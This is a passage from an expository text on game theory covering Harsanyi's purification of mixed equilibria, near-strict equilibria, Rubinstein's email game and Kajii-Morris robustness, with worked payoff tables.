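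Other penalties can replace the square. *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (2021) allows a family of penalties in games between large populations, and any limit of the resulting equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game. The best-known alternative replaces ‖sᵢ‖² with the sum of sᵢ(a) × log sᵢ(a) over i's actions. The best response then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(payoff/ε), the logit formula from statistics. Since these probabilities are never zero, no equilibrium of the changed game is pure. With ε = 0.5, the equilibrium near (A,A) in the coordination game has both players choosing A with probability 0.98.

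### When one player's choice restricts another's

Kakutani's theorem proves existence in finite games without a penalty. Unique best responses are more valuable when the players share a constraint, such as a network's capacity or a requirement that robots not collide. The permitted profiles may then form a set that is not convex or even connected. For example, if two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2) must lie between two small positive numbers, the permitted set consists of two separate curved pieces. Neither Brouwer's theorem nor Kakutani's applies to such a set. If all the players respond at once, they might also end up outside the permitted set.

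Jordan and Kamgarpour subtract the penalty and let the players respond one after another, each choosing from the strategies that the others' latest choices allow. Because every response is unique and changes continuously, a full round of responses is a continuous function from a single connected piece to itself. They show that each piece can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. In finite-dimensional space, any continuous function from a closed, bounded set of this kind to itself has a fixed point. Each player moves only once in a round, so at a fixed point nobody has moved and everyone is playing a best response. They then let ε fall to 0 as before.

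The theorem assumes that payoffs and constraints are concave in each player's own strategy, and that each player can always move away from the limits they have reached. Rosen's theorem requires the whole permitted set to be convex. A theorem Gérard Debreu published in 1952 requires every player to have a permitted strategy whatever the others do. In the example with two pieces, player 2 has no permitted strategy if x = 1/2.

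### Harsanyi's purification theorem

The penalty gives players a reason to randomise. In 1973 Harsanyi showed how the same probabilities can arise when no player randomises. He supposed that each player's payoffs differ slightly from those in the table because of private likes and dislikes, which the other players know only as a probability distribution.

In such a *disturbed game*, every player observes a random shock to their own payoffs before choosing an action, and the shocks are independent across players. A player with a particular shock is called a type. If the shocks have a continuous distribution, a tie between two actions has probability zero, so almost every type has a unique best response and plays a pure strategy. The other players do not see the shock, so to them the choice looks random. Each player's choice probabilities vary continuously with those of the other players, so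 an equilibrium exists, again by Brouwer's theorem.

What happens as the shocks shrink to zero involves two separate claims.

- **Every limit is a Nash equilibrium.** Suppose the choice probabilities converge to a profile s, and that action a pays less than action b against s. Near the limit, only types with shocks large enough to outweigh this difference choose a. The probability of such shocks tends to zero, so s gives a probability zero and uses only best responses.
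- **Every regular equilibrium is a limit.** However the small independent shocks are distributed, the disturbed games have equilibria that converge to any given regular equilibrium of the original game.

The first claim holds for every finite game and so gives another proof of Nash's theorem. The second is harder to prove, but the index suggests why it holds. As the shocks shrink, the choice probabilities follow the best-response correspondence more closely. A regular equilibrium has a nonzero index, so the disturbed game must still have an equilibrium nearby, just as it would after a small payoff change. In almost all games every equilibrium is regular, so every equilibrium, pure or mixed, can normally be approximated using the same shocks.

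### The coordination game with private shocks

Let player i receive an extra εηᵢ from choosing A instead of B, where ηᵢ has the continuous distribution function F. If the other player chooses B with probability π, then A is better than B for player i by

2(1 − π) − π + εηᵢ = 2 − 3π + εηᵢ.

Player i therefore chooses A when ηᵢ is at least (3π − 2)/ε, and B otherwise. In equilibrium both players choose B with the same probability, since a player who expects more B also chooses B more often. That probability has to satisfy

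εF⁻¹(π) = 3π − 2.

For small ε this equation has three solutions, which tend to 0, 2/3 and 1. They correspond to (A,A), the mixed equilibrium and (B,B). If ηᵢ is uniform between −1 and 1, then F⁻¹(π) = 2π − 1 and the middle solution is

π = (2 − ε)/(3 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1, π is about 0.679. Each player chooses A if their own η exceeds 0.357 and B otherwise, and only a player exactly at the threshold is indifferent. With ε = 0.01, π is 0.668. The two outer equilibria are exactly (A,A) and (B,B), because a shock of at most ε cannot outweigh a payoff gap of 1 or 2. Unbounded shocks, such as normally distributed ones, would occasionally outweigh the gap, so the pure equilibria would be reached only in the limit as ε goes to 0.

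These probabilities are the same as with a penalty of ε/2 on squares, although no player in the disturbed game wants to mix. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) prove a general equivalence of this kind in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*. If a player's shocks have a positive density everywhere and the choice probabilities vary smoothly with the payoffs, a player without shocks would choose the same probabilities under a suitable strictly convex penalty on mixed strategies. For instance, shocks with an extreme-value distribution correspond to the logarithmic penalty that yields the logit formula.

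Not every penalty can be reproduced by random shocks to payoffs. Harsanyi added the sum of the logarithms of a player's probabilities to the player's payoff to prove that almost all games have an odd number of equilibria. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that with four or more actions, no distribution of shocks leads to the same choices as this term. Penalties are therefore more flexible for proving existence, though shocks also explain how players choose.

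### Where the theorem gives no guarantee

The equilibrium (B,R) in game W is not regular, and its index is 0. Suppose that the shock to T's payoff relative to B's is symmetric about zero. Without the shock, T's payoff is at least as high as B's whatever player 2 does, so in the disturbed game player 1 chooses T with probability at least 1/2, and no equilibrium is close to (B,R), however small the shocks are. If the shocks instead always favour B and R, even by a tiny amount, (B,R) becomes an equilibrium in which every type has a strict preference. Whether (B,R) is a limit of equilibria of the disturbed games therefore depends on the shocks.

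In Basu and Weibull's two-by-two game, where T and B tie against L, the shocks determine which equilibrium the players approach as the shocks shrink. With small symmetric shocks of bounded size, player 1 plays T at least half the time, which is enough for player 2 always to play L. Player 1 then chooses whichever of T and B has the better shock, so each has probability 1/2. If the shock favours T with probability 0.9, T is played with probability 0.9. Each point on the segment of equilibria can arise from some choice of shocks. In both examples the limit gives B positive probability, although T weakly dominates it, so purification does not rule out weakly dominated actions.

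If the players' signals are not independent, a pure equilibrium may also fail to exist. In a 1982 example by Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal, two people play matching pennies after each sees a signal that has no effect on payoffs. Player 1 sees x and player 2 sees y, and all pairs with 0 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ 1 are equally likely. In equilibrium, at almost every x, player 1 must consider player 2 equally likely to show heads or tails, since otherwise player 1 could earn more than the game's value. After seeing x, player 1 regards all values of y between x and 1 as equally likely. Player 2 would therefore have to show heads on exactly half of every interval from x to 1, and hence on half of every shorter interval. No pure strategy can do this, because it assigns either heads or tails to each y. The game still has an equilibrium in which both players ignore their signals and toss their coins.

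Hans Carlsson and van Damme found that strongly correlated payoff shocks, by contrast, can leave just one equilibrium in games that would otherwise have several.

### Games played in stages

"Almost all games" refers to tables whose payoffs can vary independently. A game played in stages produces a table with built-in payoff ties between plans, and these ties alone may prevent its equilibria from being regular.

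Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, therefore attach the shocks to the final outcomes. They call a profile purifiable if it is a limit for some sequence of vanishing shocks, and strongly purifiable if it is a limit for every such sequence. The shocks are independent across players and outcomes, and their range is large enough that surprising moves sometimes happen.

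The first result concerns games in which players observe all earlier moves and payoffs have no special ties. Backward induction solves such a game by working out the last move first and then the moves before it. If nobody moves more than once along any path, the backward-induction profile is strongly purifiable and no other profile is purifiable. This covers the entry game from the discussion of perfect equilibrium. Staying out leads to a single outcome, so a shock there adds the same amount to the incumbent's payoff from planning to fight and from planning to give way. The two plans can differ in payoff only after entry, when almost every type gives way, so (Stay out, Fight) is not purifiable.

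The result changes when a player may move twice, as in the centipede game. Two players take turns to stop or continue, the total payoff grows as they continue, and backward induction has player 1 stop at once. If player 1 continues instead, the reason may be an unusually low payoff from stopping at the start or an unusually high payoff from an outcome near the end. In the second case, player 1 will probably continue again. Player 2 cannot rule this out, however small the shocks are, and may therefore continue as well. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe find that some purifiable equilibria differ from backward induction in these unreached parts of the game, and that the backward-induction profile is no longer strongly purifiable. All purifiable profiles still lead to the backward-induction outcome. If each player's shocks have the same distribution at every outcome, only the backward-induction profile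 remains purifiable.

Purification with identically distributed shocks also distinguishes between two equilibria of the beer-quiche game. In this game, a stranger, who may be tough or timid, orders breakfast in front of a bully who wants to fight only the timid. Tough strangers like beer and timid ones like quiche. Both types order beer in one equilibrium and quiche in the other, and only the beer equilibrium can be purified with such shocks. But Bhaskar and Stinchcombe also conclude that these shocks cannot justify forward induction, the reasoning that favoured (T,L) in van Damme's game with the safe payoff of 2.

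Games without a fixed end raise a further problem, as a 1998 example by Bhaskar illustrates. People live for two periods. They receive two indivisible units of a good when young and none when old, and would rather consume one unit in each period than both at once. Each young person can give a unit to the current old person, and sees only whether the previous young person did so. In one equilibrium, the young give if they have seen a gift and otherwise randomise, which punishes not giving just enough to make giving worthwhile.

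Now suppose each young person has a small private shock to their taste for generosity. Whether giving is worthwhile depends on this shock and on how the next generation will react, but not on what the present giver has seen. People therefore act the same whether or not they saw a gift, except at exact ties, which have probability zero. Giving then doesn't bring anyone a future gift, so when the shocks are small, almost nobody gives. The original equilibrium relied on indifferent people reacting to something irrelevant to their own payoffs, which no small independent shocks can reproduce.

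Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, use purifiability to support equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the parts of the past that affect payoffs. Doraszelski and Escobar (2008), in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, study games that move at random among finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the players' actions, as when firms invest, enter a market or leave it. Once the value of future play is fixed, the players face an ordinary finite game in each state, which lets Doraszelski and Escobar extend the notion of a regular equilibrium. They prove that in almost all of these games, every such equilibrium, with behaviour based only on the current state, is regular and purifiable.

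*Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that stay optimal for all sufficiently patient players. This requirement rules out most mixing, because a player who is indifferent between two actions at one level of patience usually isn't at another. It is not known which equilibria would meet the requirement when payoffs are subject to random shocks.

### Does purification explain mixing?

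Mixed equilibria look odd because people rarely seem to randomise on purpose, and because an indifferent player has no reason to choose the exact probabilities that make the *others* indifferent. Purification fully answers the first objection. In the disturbed game, almost every player has a single best action, and the probabilities describe what the other players do not know about them.

Its answer to the second point is weaker. Players choose the right thresholds only because they already expect the others to act with nearly the equilibrium probabilities, and their incentives to keep to those thresholds are as small as the shocks. For example, in matching pennies played for a dollar, with an extra payoff from heads that is uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, a player who chooses the wrong action loses half a cent on average. If player 2 shows heads 50.25 per cent of the time instead of 50,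 every type of player 1 wants to show heads. In equilibrium, almost every type strictly prefers one action, but the payoff gap between the two actions has no positive lower bound across types.

An equilibrium that can be purified may still be unstable. In the coordination game with ε = 0.1 and uniform shocks, suppose one player expects the other to play B with a probability 0.01 above its equilibrium value. The first player's probability of B then rises by 0.15, and the other player's response to that is larger still. A small error in expectations therefore leads away from the mixed equilibrium, even though that equilibrium is a limit of equilibria with strict preferences.

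Learning works better in matching pennies, a two-player zero-sum game. Hofbauer and Sandholm study players who repeatedly respond to the average of past play, with fresh payoff shocks each time. In such games, behaviour converges to the equilibrium of the disturbed game. Without the shocks, beliefs may converge to a mixed equilibrium, but behaviour never does. Convergence can fail with more players, for instance in a three-player version of matching pennies. *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* studies large populations with small differences in payoffs and finds that stability in three-by-three games often depends on how those differences are distributed. Harsanyi's theorem applies whatever the distribution, so it cannot determine which mixed equilibria people would learn to play. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) uses learning to select among mixed equilibria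 rather than justifying them all.

Some mixing may also be deliberate. A penalty taker who always shoots to the same side will be found out. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson let each player privately assign some probability t to the event that the opponent discovers their mixed strategy before choosing. Suppose that in matching pennies the opponent otherwise shows heads half the time. A player who shows heads with probability p then expects

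−t × |2p − 1|,

since an opponent who knows p will exploit any imbalance. For every positive t the only best choice is p = 1/2, so the player strictly prefers to toss the coin. Reny and Robson show that in almost all two-player games, equilibria of this kind approximate any regular equilibrium. They interpret a mixed strategy as partly deliberate randomisation and partly the opponent's uncertainty, whereas in Harsanyi's account it is uncertainty alone.

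## Weak equilibria as limits of strict ones in nearby games

A small change in payoffs can destroy any weak equilibrium of a finite game, but a different small change may make the same equilibrium strict. This matters to an analyst who is unsure of the exact payoffs. A refinement may rule out an equilibrium even though games arbitrarily close to the analyst's model have strict equilibria that converge to it. If one of those games is the true one, ruling out the equilibrium may be a mistake, because strict equilibria satisfy all the standard refinements. Fudenberg and colleagues call such an equilibrium *near strict* and would hesitate to reject it. How many equilibria are near strict depends on which games count as close.

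### A bonus in one cell

Suppose first that any payoff in the table may be slightly wrong. A profile s is then near strict if some sequence of games converges to the given one and has strict equilibria that converge to s. Fudenberg and colleagues first show that the near-strict profiles are exactly the pure Nash equilibria.

In game W, add a bonus δ > 0 to both players' payoffs at the weak equilibrium (B,R):

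| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | δ, δ |

Such a bonus makes (B,R) strict however small it is, so (B,R) is near strict in game W. The same bonus works at any pure equilibrium of any finite game, because a deviation that brought no gain before now also loses the bonus δ. Conversely, a limit of strict equilibria must be a Nash equilibrium, since the inequalities hold at least weakly in the limit. It must also be pure, because strict equilibria are pure and a finite game has only finitely many pure profiles.

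The near-strictness test is easy to pass. For example, (B,R) passes even though it is not perfect and stops being an equilibrium if the error in its payoffs is −δ instead of δ. Passing the test is therefore a reason to keep an equilibrium under consideration, but not to predict that it will be played.

Adding the mixture to the payoff table as an action of its own extends the result to mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, each player gets a third action, "toss the coin", and both receive a bonus of δ if both choose it, as if they took a little extra pleasure in that way of randomising. Both tossing the coin is then a strict equilibrium. Both referees of the paper objected, and Fudenberg and colleagues agreed that this is "an artificial device of little content". The referees preferred Harsanyi's approach, in which small private differences in taste explain the mixing. The rest of the paper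 discusses only pure equilibria.

### Decision points that nobody reaches

Changing one cell at a time makes less sense when the payoff table comes from a game tree. Suppose player 1 can choose Out, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or In, after which player 2 chooses between payoffs of (1,1) and (0,0).

| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **In** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 gets at most 1 from choosing In, so player 1 chooses Out in every equilibrium. Player 2 then gets 2 from either plan, so every equilibrium of this game is weak. The two plans are not equivalent strategies, because they lead to different payoffs if player 1 chooses In.

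(Out, Up) and (Out, Down) describe the same ending of the game, so whatever the payoffs there, player 2 gets the same from Up and Down when player 1 chooses Out. A bonus for player 2 at (Out, Up) alone would break this tie, but no change in the final payoffs can create one. Small changes in those payoffs leave Out as player 1's only best choice, so no equilibrium of this game is near strict if only the final payoffs can change.

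Fudenberg and colleagues give a general necessary condition. If an equilibrium is near strict in this sense, then every decision point that play does not reach meets one of two requirements:

- the player who would move there has ruled it out by their own earlier move, or
- the choice there makes no difference to anyone's payoff.

In the entry game, the payoffs are (1,3) if the newcomer stays out, (0,0) if it enters and the incumbent fights, and (3,1) if it enters and the incumbent gives way. The condition excludes (Stay out, Fight) because the newcomer's move keeps the incumbent from having to choose, so this equilibrium is not near strict. (Enter, Give way) reaches every decision point and is strict. Fudenberg and colleagues found no simple description of the equilibria that pass this version of the test.

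### When an unexpected move carries news

The analyst may also doubt whether the players know the payoffs exactly. Fudenberg and colleagues model this doubt by letting chance first pick one of several versions of the game, which have the same moves but different payoffs. Each player may learn something about which one was picked. One of them, the ordinary version, has nearly the original payoffs and a probability close to 1.

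Their leading example, like the entry game, has an equilibrium that rests on a threat nobody would want to carry out. To see how such an equilibrium can become strict, add a rare version of the entry game with probability ε. In it, a newcomer who enters gets 2 whatever the incumbent does, and the incumbent gets 1 from fighting and 0 from giving way. Staying out has the same payoffs as before. Only the newcomer knows which version they are in. The expected payoffs are:

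| Newcomer's plan | Fight | Give way |
|---|---|---|
| **Never enter** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Enter only in the rare version** | 1 + ε, 3 − 2ε | 1 + ε, 3 − 3ε |
| **Enter only in the ordinary version** | ε, 3ε | 3 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε |
| **Always enter** | 2ε, ε | 3 − ε, 1 − ε |

The newcomer's unique best response to Fight is to enter only in the rare version, and the incumbent's unique best response to that plan is Fight. The pair is therefore a strict equilibrium for every ε between 0 and 1. As ε shrinks, behaviour in the ordinary version remains (Stay out, Fight). The incumbent almost never sees an entry, but any entry it does see must be in the rare version, where fighting pays.

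With doubts of this kind, every pure Nash equilibrium of a finite game tree is near strict. In the proof, each player is independently "crazy" with a small probability. Each pure strategy has a crazy type whose payoffs make that strategy the best at every turn. A sane player prefers to follow the chosen equilibrium whenever anyone else is crazy. If everyone is sane, the payoffs are the original ones plus a slight reward for following the equilibrium. Because crazy opponents may play any strategy, a player may have to move at any decision point that their own earlier moves have not ruled out. A sane player who reaches an unexpected point concludes that someone else is crazy, and so strictly prefers to follow the equilibrium.

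Two restrictions keep this from justifying behaviour that is not an equilibrium. Payoffs in the rare versions of the game must stay below a fixed bound, since otherwise they could outweigh payoffs in the ordinary version however unlikely the rare versions were. The ordinary version must also stay the same as the probability of the rare versions goes to zero. Studies of reputation instead fix the probability of an unusual type and lengthen the game, which can produce outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the original game.

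In the entry example, these doubts require the newcomer to know more than the incumbent about what a price war would do to the incumbent's own profits. That could happen if the newcomer has seen a new technology, but it would be odd in many markets. Fudenberg and colleagues ask readers to consider whether an analyst would really be so uncertain.

### Private information about one's own payoffs

Now suppose that players can have private information only about their own payoffs, and that this information is independent across players. An incumbent with the ordinary payoffs then knows that giving way is better after any entry, so Fight is never the only best response and (Stay out, Fight) is no longer near strict.

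In the game with Out and In, a rare type of player 1 who likes In is enough to make Up player 2's only best response. (Out, Up) is therefore near strict and (Out, Down) is not. The equilibria discussed so far compare as follows:

| Equilibrium | Near strict if only final payoffs change | Near strict if players may know about others' payoffs | Near strict if players know only about their own |
|---|---|---|---|
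| (B,R), game W | yes | yes | yes |
| (Out, Up) | no | yes | yes |
| (Out, Down) | no | yes | no |
| (Stay out, Fight) | no | yes | no |

Some implausible threats survive even here, because a player who has surprised the others once may do so again. For example, suppose player 1 can stop at once for payoffs of (1,1) or continue. Player 2 can then stop for (0,1) or continue, and in the last case player 1 chooses between (3,3) and (2,0). Backward induction leads to (3,3). But there is also an equilibrium in which player 1 stops at once because player 2 would stop next. It is near strict if a rare type of player 1 always continues and then picks (2,0). Player 2 takes the first surprising move as a sign of that type, and stops. (A rare type of player 2 who always continues ensures that player 1's last choice matters.)

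In general, an equilibrium is near strict under independent private information exactly when it is perfect in the payoff tables of some games with arbitrarily close final payoffs. The rare types take the place of Selten's trembles. The condition allows nearby games because some equilibria, such as (B,R) in game W, are not perfect in the original game but become strict with the bonus δ.

If the players' types can be correlated, still more equilibria in games with three or more players are limits of strict equilibria in nearby games. In one of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, player 3 must decide whether to take part in a game in which players 1 and 2 play matching pennies. Taking part is safe if the other two choose independently. But an unexpected invitation may mean that players 1 and 2 are rare types whose choices are correlated, in which case player 3 does better to decline.

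Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) extend the argument to reasoning that does not assume an equilibrium. When players have slight doubts about each other's payoffs, rationality justifies only one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies. After that, players can delete only strategies that do strictly worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

### The email game

A weak equilibrium can thus be a limit of strict ones in some nearby games. However, even a strict equilibrium may not survive in all nearby games. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, call an equilibrium robust if every game with a small enough amount of uncertainty has an equilibrium with nearly the same average behaviour. The uncertainty is small if, with probability at least 1 − ε for a small ε, all players know that their own payoffs are those in the table. Otherwise, the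 payoffs may be anything. They show that many games with strict equilibria have no robust equilibrium.

The idea behind their result comes from Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. Their computers automatically exchange messages about it, any of which may get lost. Neither game is rare in Rubinstein's example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Kajii and Morris recast the example so that the unusual payoffs are unlikely. The payoffs below come from their survey, *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (2020). Two partners each decide whether to go ahead with a project or wait, and a partner who goes ahead alone loses 2.

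| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Wait** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

(Go, Go) and (Wait, Wait) are both strict. Going ahead is worthwhile only if the partner does so with probability at least 2/3.

Now suppose that with probability ε player 2 has different payoffs and will wait whatever happens. Player 2 knows which payoffs apply. If they are the original ones, player 2's computer sends player 1 a message to report this. Each computer confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, and each message is lost with probability ε. The exchange ends when a message is lost.

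| Messages sent | Probability | Received by player 1 | Received by player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (player 2 is sure to wait) | ε | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ε(1 − ε) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ε(1 − ε)² | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | ε(1 − ε)³ | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | ε(1 − ε)⁴ | 2 | 1 |

A player 1 who has received nothing does not know whether player 2 sent no message or the first message got lost. The probability that none was sent is

ε / (ε + ε(1 − ε)) = 1/(2 − ε),

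which is more than 1/2. Player 2 therefore goes ahead with probability below 1/2, and player 1 waits.

A player 2 with ordinary payoffs who has received no confirmation knows that either the first message or the confirmation was lost. Loss of the first message is again more likely, with probability 1/(2 − ε). In that case player 1 has received nothing and waits, so player 2 waits too. The same argument then applies to a player 1 who has received one message, and so on by induction. In every equilibrium both players wait, however many messages have arrived.

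With ε = 0.01 the computers send 99 messages on average. After that many messages, both players know that the payoffs are ordinary, know that the other knows it, and so on through many more layers, but they still wait. A player who goes ahead at any of these steps expects to lose more than 1/2, so the choice is not close.

### Why small payoff changes do less damage

(Go, Go) has a payoff gap of 1, so it remains strict if every payoff changes by less than 1/2. The email game does not contradict this, because the rare type's payoffs have to change by more. If the payoffs in every row of the message table stayed within 1/2 of the ordinary ones, going ahead would still be the best response to a partner who always goes ahead, so "always go" would be an equilibrium. The argument for waiting starts only if some type would wait even when sure that the partner will go. Such types can be arbitrarily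 rare, but at least one of their payoffs must differ from the ordinary one by 1/2 or more.

The other ingredient is the long chain of messages. Suppose the computers stop after at most m messages. If all of them arrive, both players can go ahead: whoever sent the last message believes with probability 1 − ε that it arrived. After any earlier failure, the old argument applies and at least one player waits. The highest possible probability that both go ahead is therefore (1 − ε)^(m+1). For ε = 0.01 this gives:

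| Messages allowed | Highest probability that both go ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 36% |
| No limit | 0% |

Every extra confirmation is another message that can go missing, so the players do best with none.

In the working paper version of their article, Kajii and Morris (1995) prove that every strict equilibrium is robust if there is a fixed upper limit on the number of possible states. The table shows why, since for any fixed m the probability tends to 1 as ε tends to 0. They caution that with a limit of M states, an ε of around 1/M brings the problem back, as the table also shows, so such an ε should not be called small.

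Strict equilibria are also robust if the players' information is independent. Player 1 could then infer nothing about what player 2 knows from not receiving a message, so the chain could not start.

A third condition, due to Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, concerns what players believe about each other's beliefs. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. Every strict equilibrium survives if, with probability close to 1, the ordinary payoffs are common p-belief for p close to 1. In the email game, the payoffs are ordinary with probability 1 − ε, but they are never common p-belief for any p ≥ 1/2. If player 1 has no messages, player 1 gives the ordinary payoffs a probability below 1/2. If player 2 has no confirmation, player 2 gives a probability below 1/2 to player 1 having received the message,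 and the same happens at each later step.

### Which equilibria are robust

Suppose each player i's action is a best response whenever i gives probability at least pᵢ to the others playing their parts. Kajii and Morris prove that the equilibrium is robust if

p₁ + … + pₙ < 1.

In the project game, waiting requires each player to assign a probability of only 1/3 to the partner waiting. The sum is 2/3, so (Wait, Wait) is robust. For (Go, Go), the sum is 4/3. In the coordination game that pays 2 at (A,A) and 1 at (B,B), the sum is 2/3 for (A,A) and 4/3 for (B,B), so here the better equilibrium is the robust one. The proof also gives a bound. If the payoffs of the coordination game are the ordinary ones with probability 1 − ε, there is an equilibrium in which both players choose A with probability at least 1 − 2ε, however complicated their information.

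A generic game with two players and two actions each has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has two strict equilibria, the robust one is the one with the smaller sum, which Harsanyi and Selten call risk dominant. The correlated payoff shocks of Carlsson and van Damme select the same equilibrium. If the game has no pure equilibrium, its mixed equilibrium is robust. The weak equilibrium of matching pennies is therefore robust, although the strict equilibrium (B,B) is not.

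Robustness, however, concerns average behaviour. In matching pennies with rare types and a chain of messages like the one above, each player can, without randomising, show heads after some numbers of messages and tails after others, and the frequency of each of the four combinations of heads and tails still approaches 1/4.

In a three-player game, even a unique equilibrium can be strict without being robust. In Kajii and Morris's example, each player chooses Heads, Tails or Safe. Safe always gives a payoff of 1/4. A player who chooses Heads or Tails gets 1 if one particular opponent chooses the other side of the coin, −1 if that opponent chooses the same side, and 0 if that opponent chooses Safe. The relevant opponent is player 3 for player 1, player 1 for player 2, and player 2 for player 3.

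Everyone playing Safe is a strict equilibrium, since a player who deviates alone gets 0 instead of 1/4. To see that there is no other, suppose player 1 sometimes plays Heads but never Tails. Then player 2 never plays Heads, so player 3 never plays Tails, and player 1 therefore has no reason to play Heads. If instead player 1 plays both Heads and Tails, player 3 must play them equally often, and player 1 would do better with Safe.

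Suppose there is a small probability ε that player 3 is bound to play Heads, and that in some of those cases player 2 is bound to play Tails. Kajii and Morris arrange the information so that whenever player 1 might be facing a player 3 who is bound to play Heads, player 1 thinks this at least 2/3 likely. Tails then gives player 1 at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which beats Safe. Player 2 thinks it at least 2/3 likely that player 1 is in this position and so plays Heads, player 3 responds with Tails, and so on around the circle. Nobody with ordinary payoffs ever plays Safe. As ε shrinks, the players' average payoff approaches 1/3, more than the strict equilibrium gives them. The argument still works if all the payoffs in the table change slightly.

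*Robust multiplicity* (2018) drops the assumption that all players can reason without limit, and finds a class of situations in which every strict equilibrium is robust. Kajii and Morris accept that people may not carry out every step of such long chains of reasoning, but they see no reason to presume that such people will act as if the payoffs were common knowledge. In the three-player game, they expect people to try to outguess each other in ways that depend heavily on what each happens to know.

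### Robust outcomes in game trees

A game tree may have no robust equilibrium even when the payoffs are almost common knowledge in Monderer and Samet's sense. Takahashi and Tercieux (2020), in *Robust equilibrium outcomes in sequential games under almost common certainty of payoffs*, attribute this to decision points that play does not reach. In their example, player 1 can end the game with payoffs (2,2) or let player 2 choose between (3,0) and (1,1). Player 2 would choose (1,1), so by backward induction player 1 ends the game.

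Suppose the game has a rare version, which occurs with probability ε and is known only to player 1, in which player 2's options are (4,2) and (3,1). In the rare version, player 1 always lets player 2 choose. If player 1 always stopped in the ordinary version, player 2 would infer the rare version whenever given the choice, and would pick the first option. Player 1 could then get 3 instead of 2 in the ordinary version by letting player 2 choose, so always stopping there cannot be part of an equilibrium.

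But there is an equilibrium in which the ordinary player 1 stops with probability 1 − ε/(1 − ε). When player 2 gets to choose, the two versions of player 1 are equally likely, and both of player 2's options have an expected payoff of 1. Player 2 picks each half the time, so the ordinary player 1 gets an average of 2 from not stopping, the same as from stopping. As ε shrinks, player 1 almost always stops, as in the original game, but player 2's plan remains far from the original one.

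Takahashi and Tercieux therefore require only that the *outcome* survive, and prove that almost every finite game tree has at least one robust outcome. If players also observe all earlier moves, the backward induction outcome is the only robust one. In the entry game, this means the newcomer enters and the incumbent gives way. Staying out is the outcome of a near-strict equilibrium because some slight doubts support it, but it is not robust because not all of them do.

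## Whether players have reason to play a weak equilibrium

The doubts about weak equilibria so far have assumed that an analyst may have the payoffs slightly wrong. Another objection applies even when everyone knows the game exactly. Suppose an adviser recommends a weak equilibrium. If the others follow the advice, at least one player could ignore it without lowering their own payoff, so why should that player follow it, and why should the others expect them to?

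### The argument from self-enforcement

In these games no outside authority enforces agreements, so a theory that advises the players has to work even when all of them know it. Van Damme calls a recommendation self-enforcing if no player has an incentive to deviate from it. The objection to weak equilibria starts from a stronger requirement:

1. A recommendation is self-enforcing only if each player does better by following it than by doing anything else.
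2. At a weak equilibrium, some player does equally well with another strategy.
3. So nothing holds that player to the recommendation, and the others cannot rely on it.

Van Damme raises this objection to mixed equilibria, where a player's only reason to randomise is to keep the other players in equilibrium, and asks why a player would want to do that. He cites Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler (1972) and Ariel Rubinstein (1991) on the difficulty of interpreting such equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten take a milder view. They prefer strict equilibria but still accept a weak equilibrium when a game has no strict one.

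Step 2 is true by definition. Step 1 requires more than van Damme's definition, which allows ties, and more than Nash did. Nash wanted a rational prediction to be unique, and he wanted players who knew it to have no reason to act against it.

In matching pennies, no recommendation of one strategy per player meets the stronger requirement. A defender of step 1 could instead recommend a *set* of actions to each player. Each recommended action should at least be a best response to some belief that the others will keep to their own sets. Deleting every action that is never a best response, and repeating this in the smaller game until no more can be deleted, leaves the largest such sets. The actions in them are called rationalizable. Only Inform is rationalizable in the prisoner's dilemma, but every action is in matching pennies and the coordination game, so the advice rules nothing out in those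 two games.

Step 3 is right that the indifferent player may do something else, but this does not always matter to the others. In the game with Out and In, player 2 is indifferent between Up and Down when player 1 chooses Out. Out is player 1's best choice against either plan, so the outcome is the same whatever player 2 intends. But at the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, if one player chooses A with a probability even slightly above 1/3, A becomes the other's only best response. A tie undermines a recommendation when the other players' incentives depend on how the indifferent player breaks it.

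### What could hold an indifferent player

The simplest reply is that an indifferent player has no reason to deviate either. Someone who normally follows advice will follow it here too. But that player would be acting out of habit, and a slight preference for another action would be enough to make them deviate.

Caution sometimes gives a better reason. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads half the time averages 0 whatever the opponent does, and any other mixture loses on average to an opponent who anticipates it. A player who is unsure of the opponent therefore has a reason to choose exactly the equilibrium mixture. This reason does not carry over to all mixed equilibria. Suppose two people want to go out together but disagree about where:

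| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 chooses opera with probability 3/5 and player 2 with probability 2/5, and each has an expected payoff of 6/5. But player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 6/5 by choosing opera with probability 2/5 instead, whereas the equilibrium mixture yields only 4/5 if player 2 chooses football. A cautious player 1 therefore has reason to choose opera with probability 2/5, which also yields 6/5 if player 2 follows the recommendation.

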